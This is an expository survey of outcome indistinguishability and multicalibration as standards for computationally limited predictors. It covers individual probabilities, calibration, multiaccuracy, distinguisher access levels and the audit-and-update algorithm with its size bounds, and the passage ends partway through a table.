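# Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration as standards for predictors with limited computing power

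## Probabilities for one-off events and the limits of computation

A predictor is a function p that gives each case x a probability p(x) that its outcome y is 1. For example, x may be a patient and y whether the patient survives five years, or x may be a date and y whether it rains. Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration are standards for judging predictors, and both come from research on algorithmic fairness. Roughly, a predictor meets them when no efficient test from a fixed class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities. These standards are of most interest when a predictor has too little computing power to get the probabilities right, though for a single patient it is unclear what a "right" probability would mean.

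### Individual probabilities

A doctor tells a patient that her chance of surviving five years is 70%. Those five years will happen only once, and at the end she will be either alive or dead, so there is no frequency to check the 70% against. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives graduating in four years and rain tomorrow as other examples of such one-off events.

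One way to interpret a 70% chance of survival is to count similar patients. If the predictor uses only age and tumour shape, many patients share the same record, and 70% can mean that 70% of them survive. Dwork and colleagues observe that this stops working once the record includes something like a genome, because each patient's record is then unique. Coarser groups raise what philosophers call the reference class problem. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within twelve months. Grouping Sam with smokers his age gives one number, grouping him by diet and exercise as well gives another, and no fact about Sam determines which grouping is correct. Adding more detail doesn't help, because the group that matches Sam shrinks until he is the only person in it.

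The disagreement can be large. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the modelling method, how the tumour was measured, the hospital that supplied the training data and the random sample of patients. On average the models separated malignant from benign tumours well. Yet with 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of each patient's estimates still spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for one patient they spanned 0.99. Larger samples reduced only part of this spread. When only the random sample varied, the average span fell from 0.22 with 400 training patients to 0.04 with 10,000. Some of the remaining spread reflects real differences between patients in Leuven, Rome and Malmö rather than disagreement about one population.

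Theorists address the puzzle by assuming that true probabilities exist, without claiming to know them. Each case x has a probability p*(x), called Nature's probability, that its outcome is 1. These probabilities may all be 0 or 1, in which case the world is deterministic. A predictor p defines a simulation that keeps the same distribution of cases but replaces each real outcome with a simulated one, which is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. If p equals p*, cases paired with simulated outcomes have the same distribution as cases paired with real outcomes.

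We can use data to compare real outcomes with simulated ones, but as Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we cannot directly compare p with p* because nobody observes p*. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) illustrate this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* with two worlds. In one, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is 0 or 1. The weather records of the two worlds look the same, so no amount of observation can tell them apart.

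Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a theorem of this kind. Suppose that no two cases share the same features, and that a method gives each new case an interval that contains p*(x) at least 90% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. If p*(x) is 1/2 for every case, the intervals must have an average length of at least 0.9, however much data there is. The data would look the same if each case had its own probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The 90% guarantee must hold in that case too, and an interval that contains a uniformly drawn number 90% of the time must cover at least nine tenths of the range on average. Assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities can allow much shorter intervals, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

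Some philosophers would drop p*. Höltgen argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which combines a choice of which features of a situation to consider with a rule for turning them into a number. Even the 1/8 probability for a face of an eight-sided die depends on ignoring how the die was thrown. Whether this view is right doesn't affect the formal definitions, which use p* to describe how outcomes relate to cases and are the same whether p* records real chances or only what happened.

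### Uncertainty that comes from limited computation

Uncertainty can come from limited computation as well as from missing information. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. The input might depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or the program might determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which nobody has had time to work out. In the second case, reasoning alone would settle the question. Standard probability theory does not allow this second kind of uncertainty. A true mathematical claim follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a consequence can never be less probable than what it follows from, so every true mathematical claim must have probability 1 from the start.

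Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives an example in which a pedestrian sees a car with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend who is no better at arithmetic offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Near a large number n, the fraction of numbers that are prime is about 1/ln n, which here is roughly 0.06. The plate is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime, since half of all numbers are even and none of those except 2 is prime. By the same reasoning, the chance is multiplied by 3/2 because 3 does not divide the number, and by 5/4 because 5 does not. The result is about 22%, or nearer 24% without the rounding. At 10 to 1, a bet that the number is prime breaks even at a probability of 1/11, about 9%, so it is worth taking.

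The bet that 7614829 is prime loses, because the number equals 271 × 28099. The answer was fixed all along, so p* for this number is 0. The 22% estimate was still reasonable, because roughly that fraction of numbers this size that survive the same checks are prime, and a bettor who took such bets repeatedly would make money. The sensible probability also depends on how much computation is done. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder and raises the estimate to about 26%, while continuing to divide by primes up to 271 lowers it to 0. Kosoy later built a theory of optimal estimators from this idea.

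Cryptography provides a more extreme case. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers conjecture that such programs exist. Anyone with the seed can compute every bit, but without it no efficient forecaster does appreciably better than giving each next bit a probability of 1/2. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use pseudorandom generators to argue that whether an object looks random or structured depends on the observer's computing power.

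Dwork and colleagues apply this idea to predictions about people. Suppose p*(x) is 1 for half of the cases and 0 for the other half, and no efficient procedure can tell the two halves apart. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is off by 1/2 in every case. Yet this is the best an efficient predictor can do, and no efficient observer would notice if the outcomes were decided by fair coin flips instead. Distance from p* is therefore a poor measure of how well a predictor with limited computing power has done.

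### Loss and the best member of a class

Machine learning mostly uses a different measure, a loss, which is a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Squared loss is (y − p(x))², so a forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. Squared loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. With the same chance of rain, its average is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to seek a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and he proposed squared loss in 1950. Log loss,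 the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper.

Squared loss has a useful link to Nature's probabilities. Since y − p*(x) averages to zero for every x, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(y − p(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(y − p*(x))²]

The last term is the same for every predictor, so of two predictors, the one with the lower expected squared loss is closer to p* on average, even though nobody can observe p*. Roth and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who believes in a 1/2 chance of rain every day must give up that belief on meeting someone whose forecasts have lower squared error on new data. Gopalan and Hu point out that the loss alone doesn't show why it is high, since outcomes may be random, or they may be deterministic but too complicated for the available predictors.

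A hypothesis class is a set of predictors, such as all those that forecast rain from humidity alone. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the truth, which here would mean that the chance of rain depends only on humidity. Best-in-class risk is the lowest expected loss that any member of the class achieves. If the best humidity rule has an expected squared loss of 0.18, the best-in-class risk is 0.18, even if a predictor that used a barometer would do much better. Agnostic learning means coming close to the best-in-class risk without assuming realizability. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) describes a version for yes-or-no classification, in which the learner's error rate may exceed that of the best hypothesis by at most a small ε.

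Realizability is usually false for a limited predictor. No quick rule of mental arithmetic tests every seven-digit number for primality, so a class of such rules does not contain the truth about licence plates. The choice of loss therefore matters. Under realizability, p* is the best predictor in the class under every proper loss. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The best predictor in the class under squared loss may therefore differ from the best under log loss. A low average loss also does not rule out bad forecasts for a particular kind of case, such as days in September.

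### Calibration and its weakness

A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v it uses, a fraction v of the cases given that forecast have outcome 1. For example, 70% of the cases forecast at 70% have outcome 1. This makes forecasts safe to act on. In an example of Höltgen's, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 3. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so the umbrella is worth taking when p is above 1/4. If the forecasts are calibrated over some stretch of days, then even if the weather is deterministic, the total loss from following this rule equals the total the forecasts implied, and no other cut-off would have led to a smaller loss.

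Calibration is nonetheless very easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days given that forecast. Höltgen's pedestrian, relying on these forecasts, would carry the umbrella every day. Similarly, a hospital could give every patient the overall survival rate and be calibrated without knowing which patients are in danger.

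Dawid illustrates the point with weather that alternates between wet and dry days. One forecaster predicts a 50% chance of rain every day. Another predicts 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and is never wrong. Both are calibrated, but the first has a squared loss of 0.25 a day and the second has a loss of 0. Testing calibration on only every second day also distinguishes them, because the first forecaster still predicts 50% on those days, when it either always rains or never does.

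Tests on parts of the population therefore catch errors that calibration over the whole population misses. But the choice of parts to test has to be limited. Roth and colleagues note that a predictor that is exactly right on every group, including groups of one, must be p* itself, which can't be learned from a realistic amount of data.

### Three candidate standards

A predictor might be judged by how close its predictions come to Nature's probabilities, by whether its loss is near the lowest in some hypothesis class, or by whether it passes every test in a fixed class. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are based on the third standard.

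The discussion below starts with proofs, which can establish that predictors meeting a standard exist, what resources it takes to build them, and when meeting one standard guarantees meeting another, always under the theorem's assumptions. Measurements come next. They show how well particular trained models do on particular tests and data, but a model that passes those tests may fail one that nobody ran. The philosophical arguments come last, because neither a theorem nor an experiment can settle whether passing the tests is the right thing to want from a reasoner, especially one that is part of the world it predicts.

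## What passing every test means

Multicalibration grew out of a worry about fairness in decisions such as lending. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. Members of one community are poor on average and unlikely to repay, so a learning algorithm optimized for the bank's returns may distinguish finely among other customers but give everyone in this community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated on the community, but the bank still turns down the members who would have repaid.

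Other researchers had proposed comparing errors across groups instead. One such criterion, balance, requires that people who turn out to repay have the same average prediction in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object to it with an example of rain forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in the other, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. Nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance, so the forecasts could hardly have been better. They still violate balance, because the sunny days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second.

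The same reasoning limits the groups for which a predictor must be accurate. Suppose an auditor finds, after the outcomes are in, a set of people who repaid more often than the bank predicted. They may have been lucky, or the algorithm may have missed something in their records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy only for groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data at the time, such as people who share some combination of four attributes. But they require it for all such groups, however much the groups overlap and whether or not they have anything to do with race or gender.

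### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let C be a class of test functions, each of which gives every case x a weight c(x) between −1 and 1. A group is the special case in which members have weight 1 and everyone else has weight 0. A predictor p is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance τ, if

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ τ for every c in C.

For a group, the quantity between the bars is the group's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its outcome rate and its average prediction. If a group makes up a fifth of the population and its predictions are 10 percentage points too low on average, the weighted error is 0.02. Since y averages to p*(x) for each x, replacing y with p*(x) leaves the expectation unchanged. With τ = 0, the condition therefore means that every test function is orthogonal to p − p* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025, *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*).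 *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to complexity theory, where Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan constructed such predictors in 2009, before the idea had its current name.

A multiaccurate predictor can be far off on every case. Suppose each case has two features, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The outcome has probability 0.9 when a = b and 0.1 otherwise. Let C contain every test function that depends on a alone or on b alone, and consider a predictor that gives 0.5 to every case. It is 0.4 too low when a = b and 0.4 too high otherwise. Among the cases with a = 1, half have b = 1 and half have b = 0, so the errors cancel. The same is true for a = 0 and for either value of b. The predictor is therefore exactly multiaccurate for C.

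The same is true of a predictor that reverses the two probabilities, giving 0.1 when a = b and 0.9 otherwise. It is 0.8 too low on half of the cases and 0.8 too high on the rest, and these errors cancel in the same way.

Calibration exposes the inverted predictor, because 90% of the cases to which it gives 0.1 have outcome 1. Multicalibration makes this check part of every test, by letting the weight depend on the prediction as well as on the case. A predictor is multicalibrated for C, with tolerance τ, if

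|E[c(x) w(p(x)) (y − p(x))]| ≤ τ for every c in C and every function w from [0, 1] to [−1, 1].

For a given c, the left side is largest when w is +1 at the predictions where the weighted error is positive on average and −1 where it is negative. The condition is therefore the same as

E | E[c(x)(y − p(x)) | p(x)] | ≤ τ.

Errors at different predictions can no longer cancel. Setting w to 1 everywhere recovers multiaccuracy, and setting c to 1 everywhere gives calibration over the whole population.

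The constant 0.5 survives this stricter check. It makes only one prediction, so w has nothing to tell apart, and the constant is multicalibrated for all tests on a single feature. To expose it we need a test function that uses both features. If c is +1 when a = b and −1 otherwise, the errors of +0.4 and −0.4 both contribute +0.4, and the average weighted error is 0.4. The size of the error for each predictor and test is as follows:

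| Test | Nature's probabilities | Constant 0.5 | Inverted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of a alone or of b alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration over the whole population | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| +1 when a = b, −1 otherwise | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Multiaccuracy also allows a predictor to treat identical people differently. Dwork and colleagues point out that if everyone's true probability is 1/2, a predictor that assigns 0s and 1s at random is multiaccurate for any class of limited complexity. Multicalibration rules this out, since half of the people with a prediction of 0 would have outcome 1.

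Calibrated multiaccuracy lies between the two conditions. It requires multiaccuracy for C but calibration only over the whole population, so a predictor can satisfy it without being multicalibrated. This happens in the example if Nature's probabilities are changed to 0.5 when b = 0, 0.1 when b = 1 and a = 0, and 0.9 when b = 1 and a = 1. A predictor that gives 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1 is then calibrated over the population, and its average prediction is correct for each value of a and each value of b. But among the cases with b = 1 and a prediction of 0.3, only 10% have outcome 1.

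### Versions of the definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues originally defined multicalibration group by group. For every group S in C and every prediction v, the outcome rate among members of S with prediction v must be within α of v. The definition exempts slices of a group too small to estimate from a sample, and these slices together make up at most a fraction α of the group. Small groups get the same protection as large ones. The averaged formula above is more lenient for small groups. With τ = 0.001, the average prediction can be off by 0.1 for a group that makes up 1% of the population, but only by 0.002 for a group that makes up half of it.

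The two kinds of definition differ in degree. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for groups, they imply each other if C also contains the complement of each of its groups. Translating between them worsens the tolerance, but only by a fixed power.

A stronger version requires the predictor to be accurate on every group at once for most predictions. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) gives two names for it, swap multicalibration and strict multicalibration. Dwork, Lin and colleagues use a grid of m rows and m columns to show that it differs from the ordinary version. A cell's outcome is 1 when its row number is at least its column number, and the prediction for every cell in row k is k/m. These predictions are calibrated because k of the m cells in row k have outcome 1.

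Now let group k consist of only those k cells. All of them have outcome 1, but their prediction is only k/m. So at nearly every predicted value, some group's prediction is wrong, by about 1/2 in the middle rows. Yet each group is at most 1/m of the population, so its averaged error approaches 0 as the grid grows, and the predictor is multicalibrated in the averaged sense. The difference between the versions is again partly a matter of tolerance, since rounding a multicalibrated predictor's predictions to a coarser scale makes it strictly multicalibrated with a larger error.

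### Outcome indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) starts from an observer who tries to tell reality from the predictor's simulation. A distinguisher A takes a case x with an outcome, which is either the real outcome y or a simulated outcome ỹ, and accepts or rejects it. A predictor p satisfies OI for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if

|Pr[A(x, y; p) accepts] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) accepts]| ≤ ε for every A in the class.

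The quantity on the left is A's advantage.

A predictor passes a distinguisher when the distinguisher accepts real and simulated outcomes at nearly the same rate, whether that rate is high or low. Accepting simulated outcomes more often than real ones reveals a difference, just as accepting them less often does, so acceptance is not a mark of approval. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with the tests in the older forecasting literature, which a forecaster wants to pass and which true probabilities almost always pass.

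The p after the semicolon stands for the access the distinguisher has to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what happened to the patient or a random draw from the program's predicted probability.

- With no access, the board sees only the file and the outcome.
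- With sample access, it also sees the probability that the program gave this patient.
- With oracle access, it can run the program on any other patient, for example to check how the program treats similar people.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

Each level lets the board do everything the levels listed above it allow. In the two-feature world, a board with sample access can expose the inverted predictor without looking at a or b. It accepts when the prediction is 0.1 and the outcome is 1, which happens in 45% of cases with real outcomes and 5% with simulated ones.

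Oracle access is powerful because the board can choose its questions after seeing the file. Suppose instead that the board could study the program for as long as it liked beforehand, but could bring only a ten-bit note to the audit, where it would see the file, the outcome and the prediction. A class of sample-access distinguishers with one version of the board for each of the 1,024 possible notes already covers anything the board could do, so the advance study adds nothing. Dwork and colleagues prove this for notes of any fixed length. The argument doesn't apply to real oracle access, and a predictor may have to be much larger to pass an audit with oracle access.

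A board with m files can detect more than a board with one, but the gain is limited. If we replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time, and the board's acceptance rate changes by ε over the m replacements, then the average change per replacement is at least ε/m. A board with a single file could fill in the other files itself, put its own file at a random position, and obtain that average change as its advantage. If the class includes this single-file board, a predictor that keeps single-file advantages below ε/m also keeps m-file advantages below ε.

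The board does not see Nature's probabilities at any of the four levels, as Rothblum emphasises in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*. Dwork and colleagues show why a standard that revealed them would be too demanding. Suppose a distinguisher received a real outcome together with either p*(x) or p(x), and rejected with probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number it received. If the world is deterministic, p*(x) always equals the outcome, so the distinguisher never rejects p*(x) but rejects p(x) with probability E|p*(x) − p(x)|. To pass this one simple test, p would therefore have to be close to p*, which a predictor with limited computing power usually cannot achieve.

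### From groups to distinguishers and back

OI with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and OI with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, for suitably matched classes of groups and distinguishers. The link is a short calculation. Write A(x, 1) = 1 if the distinguisher accepts case x with outcome 1, and A(x, 1) = 0 if it rejects, and define A(x, 0) likewise. For a fixed x, the distinguisher accepts a real outcome with probability

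p*(x) A(x, 1) + (1 − p*(x)) A(x, 0).

For a simulated outcome, p(x) takes the place of p*(x). Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the cases gives

Pr[A(x, y) accepts] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) accepts] = E[(p*(x) − p(x)) (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))].

The last factor, A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), is a test function with values −1, 0 and 1, so a distinguisher's advantage is the size of a weighted prediction error. For example, suppose a distinguisher accepts outcome 1 when a = b and outcome 0 when a and b differ. Its test function is +1 when a = b and −1 otherwise, the same function that detected the error in the constant prediction 0.5. The distinguisher accepts 90% of cases with real outcomes and 50% of cases with outcomes simulated from the constant, so its advantage is 0.4, as before.

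Dwork and colleagues prove the equivalence for groups with a translation in each direction. To turn a group S into a distinguisher, let the distinguisher accept when x is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is then

Pr[x in S] × |outcome rate in S − average prediction in S|.

Suppose every group in C contains at least a share γ of the population. If none of these distinguishers has an advantage greater than αγ, then the average prediction on every group is within α of that group's outcome rate. In the example, the cases with a = b make up half of the population and have an outcome rate of 0.9. Against a predictor that always outputs 0.5, this group's distinguisher has an advantage of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2.

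A distinguisher defines two groups, where S₁ contains the cases it accepts when the outcome is 1 and S₀ contains the cases it accepts when the outcome is 0. Its advantage is at most the sum, over the two groups, of the group's share of cases times the gap between the group's outcome rate and its average prediction. If both gaps are at most ε/2, the advantage is at most ε. For the distinguisher that detected the constant prediction, S₁ contains the cases with a = b and S₀ contains the rest. Each group has a share of 1/2 and a gap of 0.4, so the sum is again 0.4. Checking membership in these groups takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher, so efficient distinguishers correspond to efficiently identifiable groups.

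Rounding the predictions to m possible values divides each group S into slices, each containing the members of S with a particular prediction v. Multicalibration on S then means accuracy on every slice that is not exempt. For a given slice, the distinguisher accepts when x is in S, the prediction is v and the outcome is 1. It needs sample access because it uses the prediction. Its advantage is the slice's share of the population times the gap between the slice's outcome rate and v.

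The definition exempts slices smaller than a fraction α/m of their group, so every remaining slice contains at least αγ/m of the population. An advantage of at most α²γ/m therefore guarantees gaps of at most α. This can be demanding. With ten possible predictions, groups of at least 10% of the population and α = 0.1, the advantage can be at most 0.0001.

In the other direction, take a distinguisher with sample access. For each outcome and each possible prediction v, form the group of cases that it accepts with that outcome and prediction, which gives 2m groups. Suppose that p is multicalibrated on all of them with tolerance α. The distinguisher's advantage is at most the sum, over outcomes and predictions, of the matching slice's share times its gap. For each outcome, the slices do not overlap, so the shares of the non-exempt slices add up to at most 1, and these slices contribute at most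 α. There are at most m exempt slices, each with a share below α/m and a gap of at most 1, so they also contribute at most α. The total over both outcomes is at most 4α, so multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 guarantees OI with tolerance ε.

We can also state these conditions as comparisons of whole distributions. Dwork, Lin and colleagues call a predictor multicalibrated if, for every c in C, the triple (c(x), p(x), y) has nearly the same distribution as (c(x), p(x), ỹ). Removing p(x) from both triples gives multiaccuracy, and removing c(x) gives calibration. Gopalan and Hu explain the calibration case: among the cases with prediction v, a simulated outcome is 1 with probability v by construction, so the real pairs match the simulated ones if and only if a fraction v of the real outcomes are also 1. This version works best when c takes only a few values. If c(x) were different for every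 case, it would identify the case, and matching the distributions would force p to nearly equal p*.

### What a predictor that passes can still get wrong

Multicalibration gives a forecast a definite meaning. If a multicalibrated predictor gives Sam a 70% chance of surviving the year, then in each sufficiently large group in C that includes him, about 70% of the members with the same forecast survive. This holds for smokers his age and for people with his diet and exercise habits, if both groups are in C, so we don't need to decide which is the correct reference class.

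Multicalibration does not determine Sam's own probability, because two multicalibrated predictors can disagree about him. In the two-feature world, p* and the constant 0.5 are both multicalibrated for tests on a single feature, but they differ by 0.4 on every case.

A predictor that passes can therefore be a false model of the world. Dwork and colleagues accept this and conclude that trying to recover Nature's true laws from observation is futile, since no efficient analyst could refute the simpler random model that an OI predictor provides. The constant 0.5 is such a model. It treats each outcome as a fair coin flip, although whether a equals b largely determines the outcome.

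But this conclusion depends on the class of tests, and the constant fails with a slightly larger class. If C includes groups defined by two features at once, the cases with a = 1 and b = 1 form a group with a share of 1/4 and a gap of 0.4, so the weighted error is 0.1. Larger classes can miss patterns too. Suppose each case has ten independent, evenly split features, and the outcome has probability 0.9 when an even number of them are 1 and 0.1 otherwise. Any nine features give no information about whether that number is even, so the constant 0.5 passes every test that uses nine or fewer.

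As Roth and colleagues noted, only p* is exactly right on every possible group. A predictor p that is right on every group to within a small tolerance must also be close to p*. One of those groups consists of the cases where p*(x) is greater than p(x), and another consists of the remaining cases. If the weighted error on each is at most ε, then E|p*(x) − p(x)|, which is the sum of the two errors, is at most 2ε. In general nobody can identify these two groups efficiently, so a class of efficient tests need not include them. The choice of C thus determines how much a passing predictor has to get right, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it.

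The choice of features also matters. If the records contain a but not b, then half of the cases with each value of a have outcome 1, and no test on those records can improve on the constant 0.5, however much computing power it uses. Adding b makes the error detectable. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a genome, which, however detailed, does not show whether someone will repay a loan. When new information becomes available, they suggest starting from the old predictor, adding distinguishers that use the new features, and correcting the predictor until it passes those too.

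Better records would not remove every objection about fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim to prevent discrimination that arises when an algorithm learns from data, not unfairness in the data themselves. If a community's incomes are low because of past discrimination, even predictions equal to p* would carry its effects into new lending decisions, and a lender might have reason to depart from them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think p* is a better benchmark for genetic risk. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would give them misleading predictions. Multicalibration instead requires accurate predictions both among Ashkenazi Jews and among everyone else, even if this means more false alarms in the higher-risk group.

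## Proofs that such predictors exist, and what they cost

A class of tests may contain millions of overlapping groups, and correcting a predictor on one group can make it worse on another. Nature's probabilities pass every test, but they may be too complex to compute. Much simpler predictors also pass, and the proof is an algorithm that builds one by repeatedly finding a test the predictor fails and correcting the predictor.

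### The audit-and-update algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used the algorithm for multicalibration, and Dwork and colleagues extended it to all four levels of access. The algorithm starts with a predictor that assigns every case a probability of 1/2, then repeats two steps.

1. Audit: search the class for a test function c whose weighted error Δ = E[c(x)(y − p(x))] is greater than ε in absolute value. If there is none, stop.
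2. Update: replace p(x) with p(x) + Δc(x), then clip the result, so that values above 1 become 1 and values below 0 become 0.

If the algorithm stops, the predictor passes every test. To prove that it must stop, we track the average squared distance from Nature's probabilities, E[(p* − p)²]. This differs from the expected squared loss only by a constant, so the two fall by the same amount. Before clipping, an update changes the distance to

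E[(p* − p − Δc)²] = E[(p* − p)²] − 2Δ E[c(p* − p)] + Δ² E[c²].

Since y averages to p*(x) for each x, E[c(p* − p)] equals Δ, and the middle term is −2Δ². The last term is at most Δ², because c lies between −1 and 1. The distance therefore falls by at least Δ². Clipping p to the range from 0 to 1 can only bring it closer to p*, because p* always lies in that range. So correcting a violation of size β lowers the squared loss by at least β².

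The squared distance starts at no more than 1/4, because the initial prediction is 1/2 and no probability is more than 1/2 away from it. Each round reduces the squared distance by more than ε², so there are at most 1/(4ε²) rounds, which is 25 for ε = 0.1 and 2,500 for ε = 0.01. Dwork and colleagues take steps half as long, which changes only the constant in this bound.

In the two-feature example, where the outcome has probability 0.9 when a = b and 0.1 otherwise, one round is enough. The test c(x), which is +1 when a = b and −1 otherwise, has a weighted error of 0.4 against the constant prediction 0.5. Adding 0.4c(x) to that prediction gives the true probabilities. The expected squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16, or 0.4².

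Multicalibration can take more rounds, because one correction may cause a new failure. The earlier predictor that was calibrated but not multicalibrated predicts 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1. The true probabilities are 0.5 when b = 0, 0.1 when a = 0 and b = 1, and 0.9 when both features are 1. In the group with b = 1, a prediction of 0.3 is therefore 0.2 too high. The algorithm can shift a group's predictions by their average error instead of by Δ, so it lowers these from 0.3 to 0.1.

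The cases still predicted at 0.3 now all have b = 0 and a true probability of 0.5, so the predictor is no longer calibrated even over the whole population. But the correction moved the predictions for a quarter of the cases 0.2 closer to the true probabilities, which lowered the squared loss by 0.01. Three more corrections of the same size bring the predictor to p*. The algorithm can't return to an earlier predictor, because every correction lowers the loss.

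Dwork and colleagues note that the number of rounds stays limited even if the auditor adds tests based on new features midway, because each update still uses up more than ε² of the original 1/4.

### The regularity lemma

Complexity theorists had found the main idea earlier, for a different purpose. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved what is now called the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009). Given any function g with values from 0 to 1 and any class of test functions, they construct a function h by combining about 1/ε² of the tests. Every test in the class then has the same correlation with h as with g, to within ε. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan note in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) that this property is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

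The name comes from graph theory. Suppose the cases are all pairs of people in a large social network, and g is 1 for pairs who know each other. Each test picks out the pairs with one person in each of two sets. The lemma gives an approximate network h with nearly the right density of acquaintance between any two sets. Building h takes about 1/ε² pairs of sets, however many people there are. Frieze and Kannan had already proved this for graphs, and Trevisan and colleagues based their proof partly on that one and partly on an argument by Impagliazzo about hard computational problems.

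That proof is close to the audit-and-update algorithm, but it uses steps of fixed length ε and keeps an unclipped running sum of the chosen tests, which it clips only to read off h. This makes h simple, since it is a clipped weighted sum of tests. However, an update may leave h unchanged where the sum is already far below 0 or far above 1. Trevisan and colleagues therefore add a term measuring this overshoot to the squared distance, and show that the total still falls by at least ε² each round.

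Trevisan and colleagues give a second proof, which treats the problem as a game where one player chooses a simple predictor and the other chooses a test. By the min-max theorem, either some mixture of simple predictors passes every test, or there is a single mixture of tests that every simple predictor fails. The second option is impossible. A mixture of tests gives each case a weight, and a predictor can pass it by giving each case the average of g among cases of similar weight. Such a predictor is simple enough for the first player to choose. Some mixture of simple predictors must therefore pass every test, although this proof gives a weaker bound on the complexity of h, roughly 1/ε⁴.

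### How large the predictor becomes

Dwork and colleagues describe predictors and distinguishers as circuits (networks of logic gates) and measure their size by the number of gates. Suppose each distinguisher has at most s gates. The update uses c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), so each round adds to the predictor two copies of the successful distinguisher, one for each outcome, and a few gates for arithmetic. If the only prediction a distinguisher receives is the one for the current case, the predictor's existing output can feed both copies. Every round then adds about the same number of gates, and the final size is O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε².

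The predictor grows much faster when distinguishers can query predictions for other patients, because the circuit needs a separate copy of the current predictor to answer each query. With q queries, the two copies of the distinguisher contain 2q copies of the predictor in addition to the original, so each round multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. With ten queries and ε = 0.1, 25 rounds could multiply it by 21²⁵, or about 10³³. Without queries, the same 25 rounds would add only about 75s gates.

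When distinguishers read the predictor's code, the bound depends on how fast they may grow with the length of that code. If their size can be any fixed power of the length, each round may raise the predictor's size to a fixed power. If their size grows only with the square root of the length, the bound is just O(s/ε⁴). The bounds for the main cases are as follows:

| What distinguishers can use | Effect of one round on the predictor | Bound on its final size |
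|---|---|---|
| At most the prediction for the case | Adds about 3s gates | O(s/ε²) |
| Up to q queries about any cases | Multiplies its size by about 2q + 1 | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The code, with polynomial-size distinguishers | Raises its size to a fixed power | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

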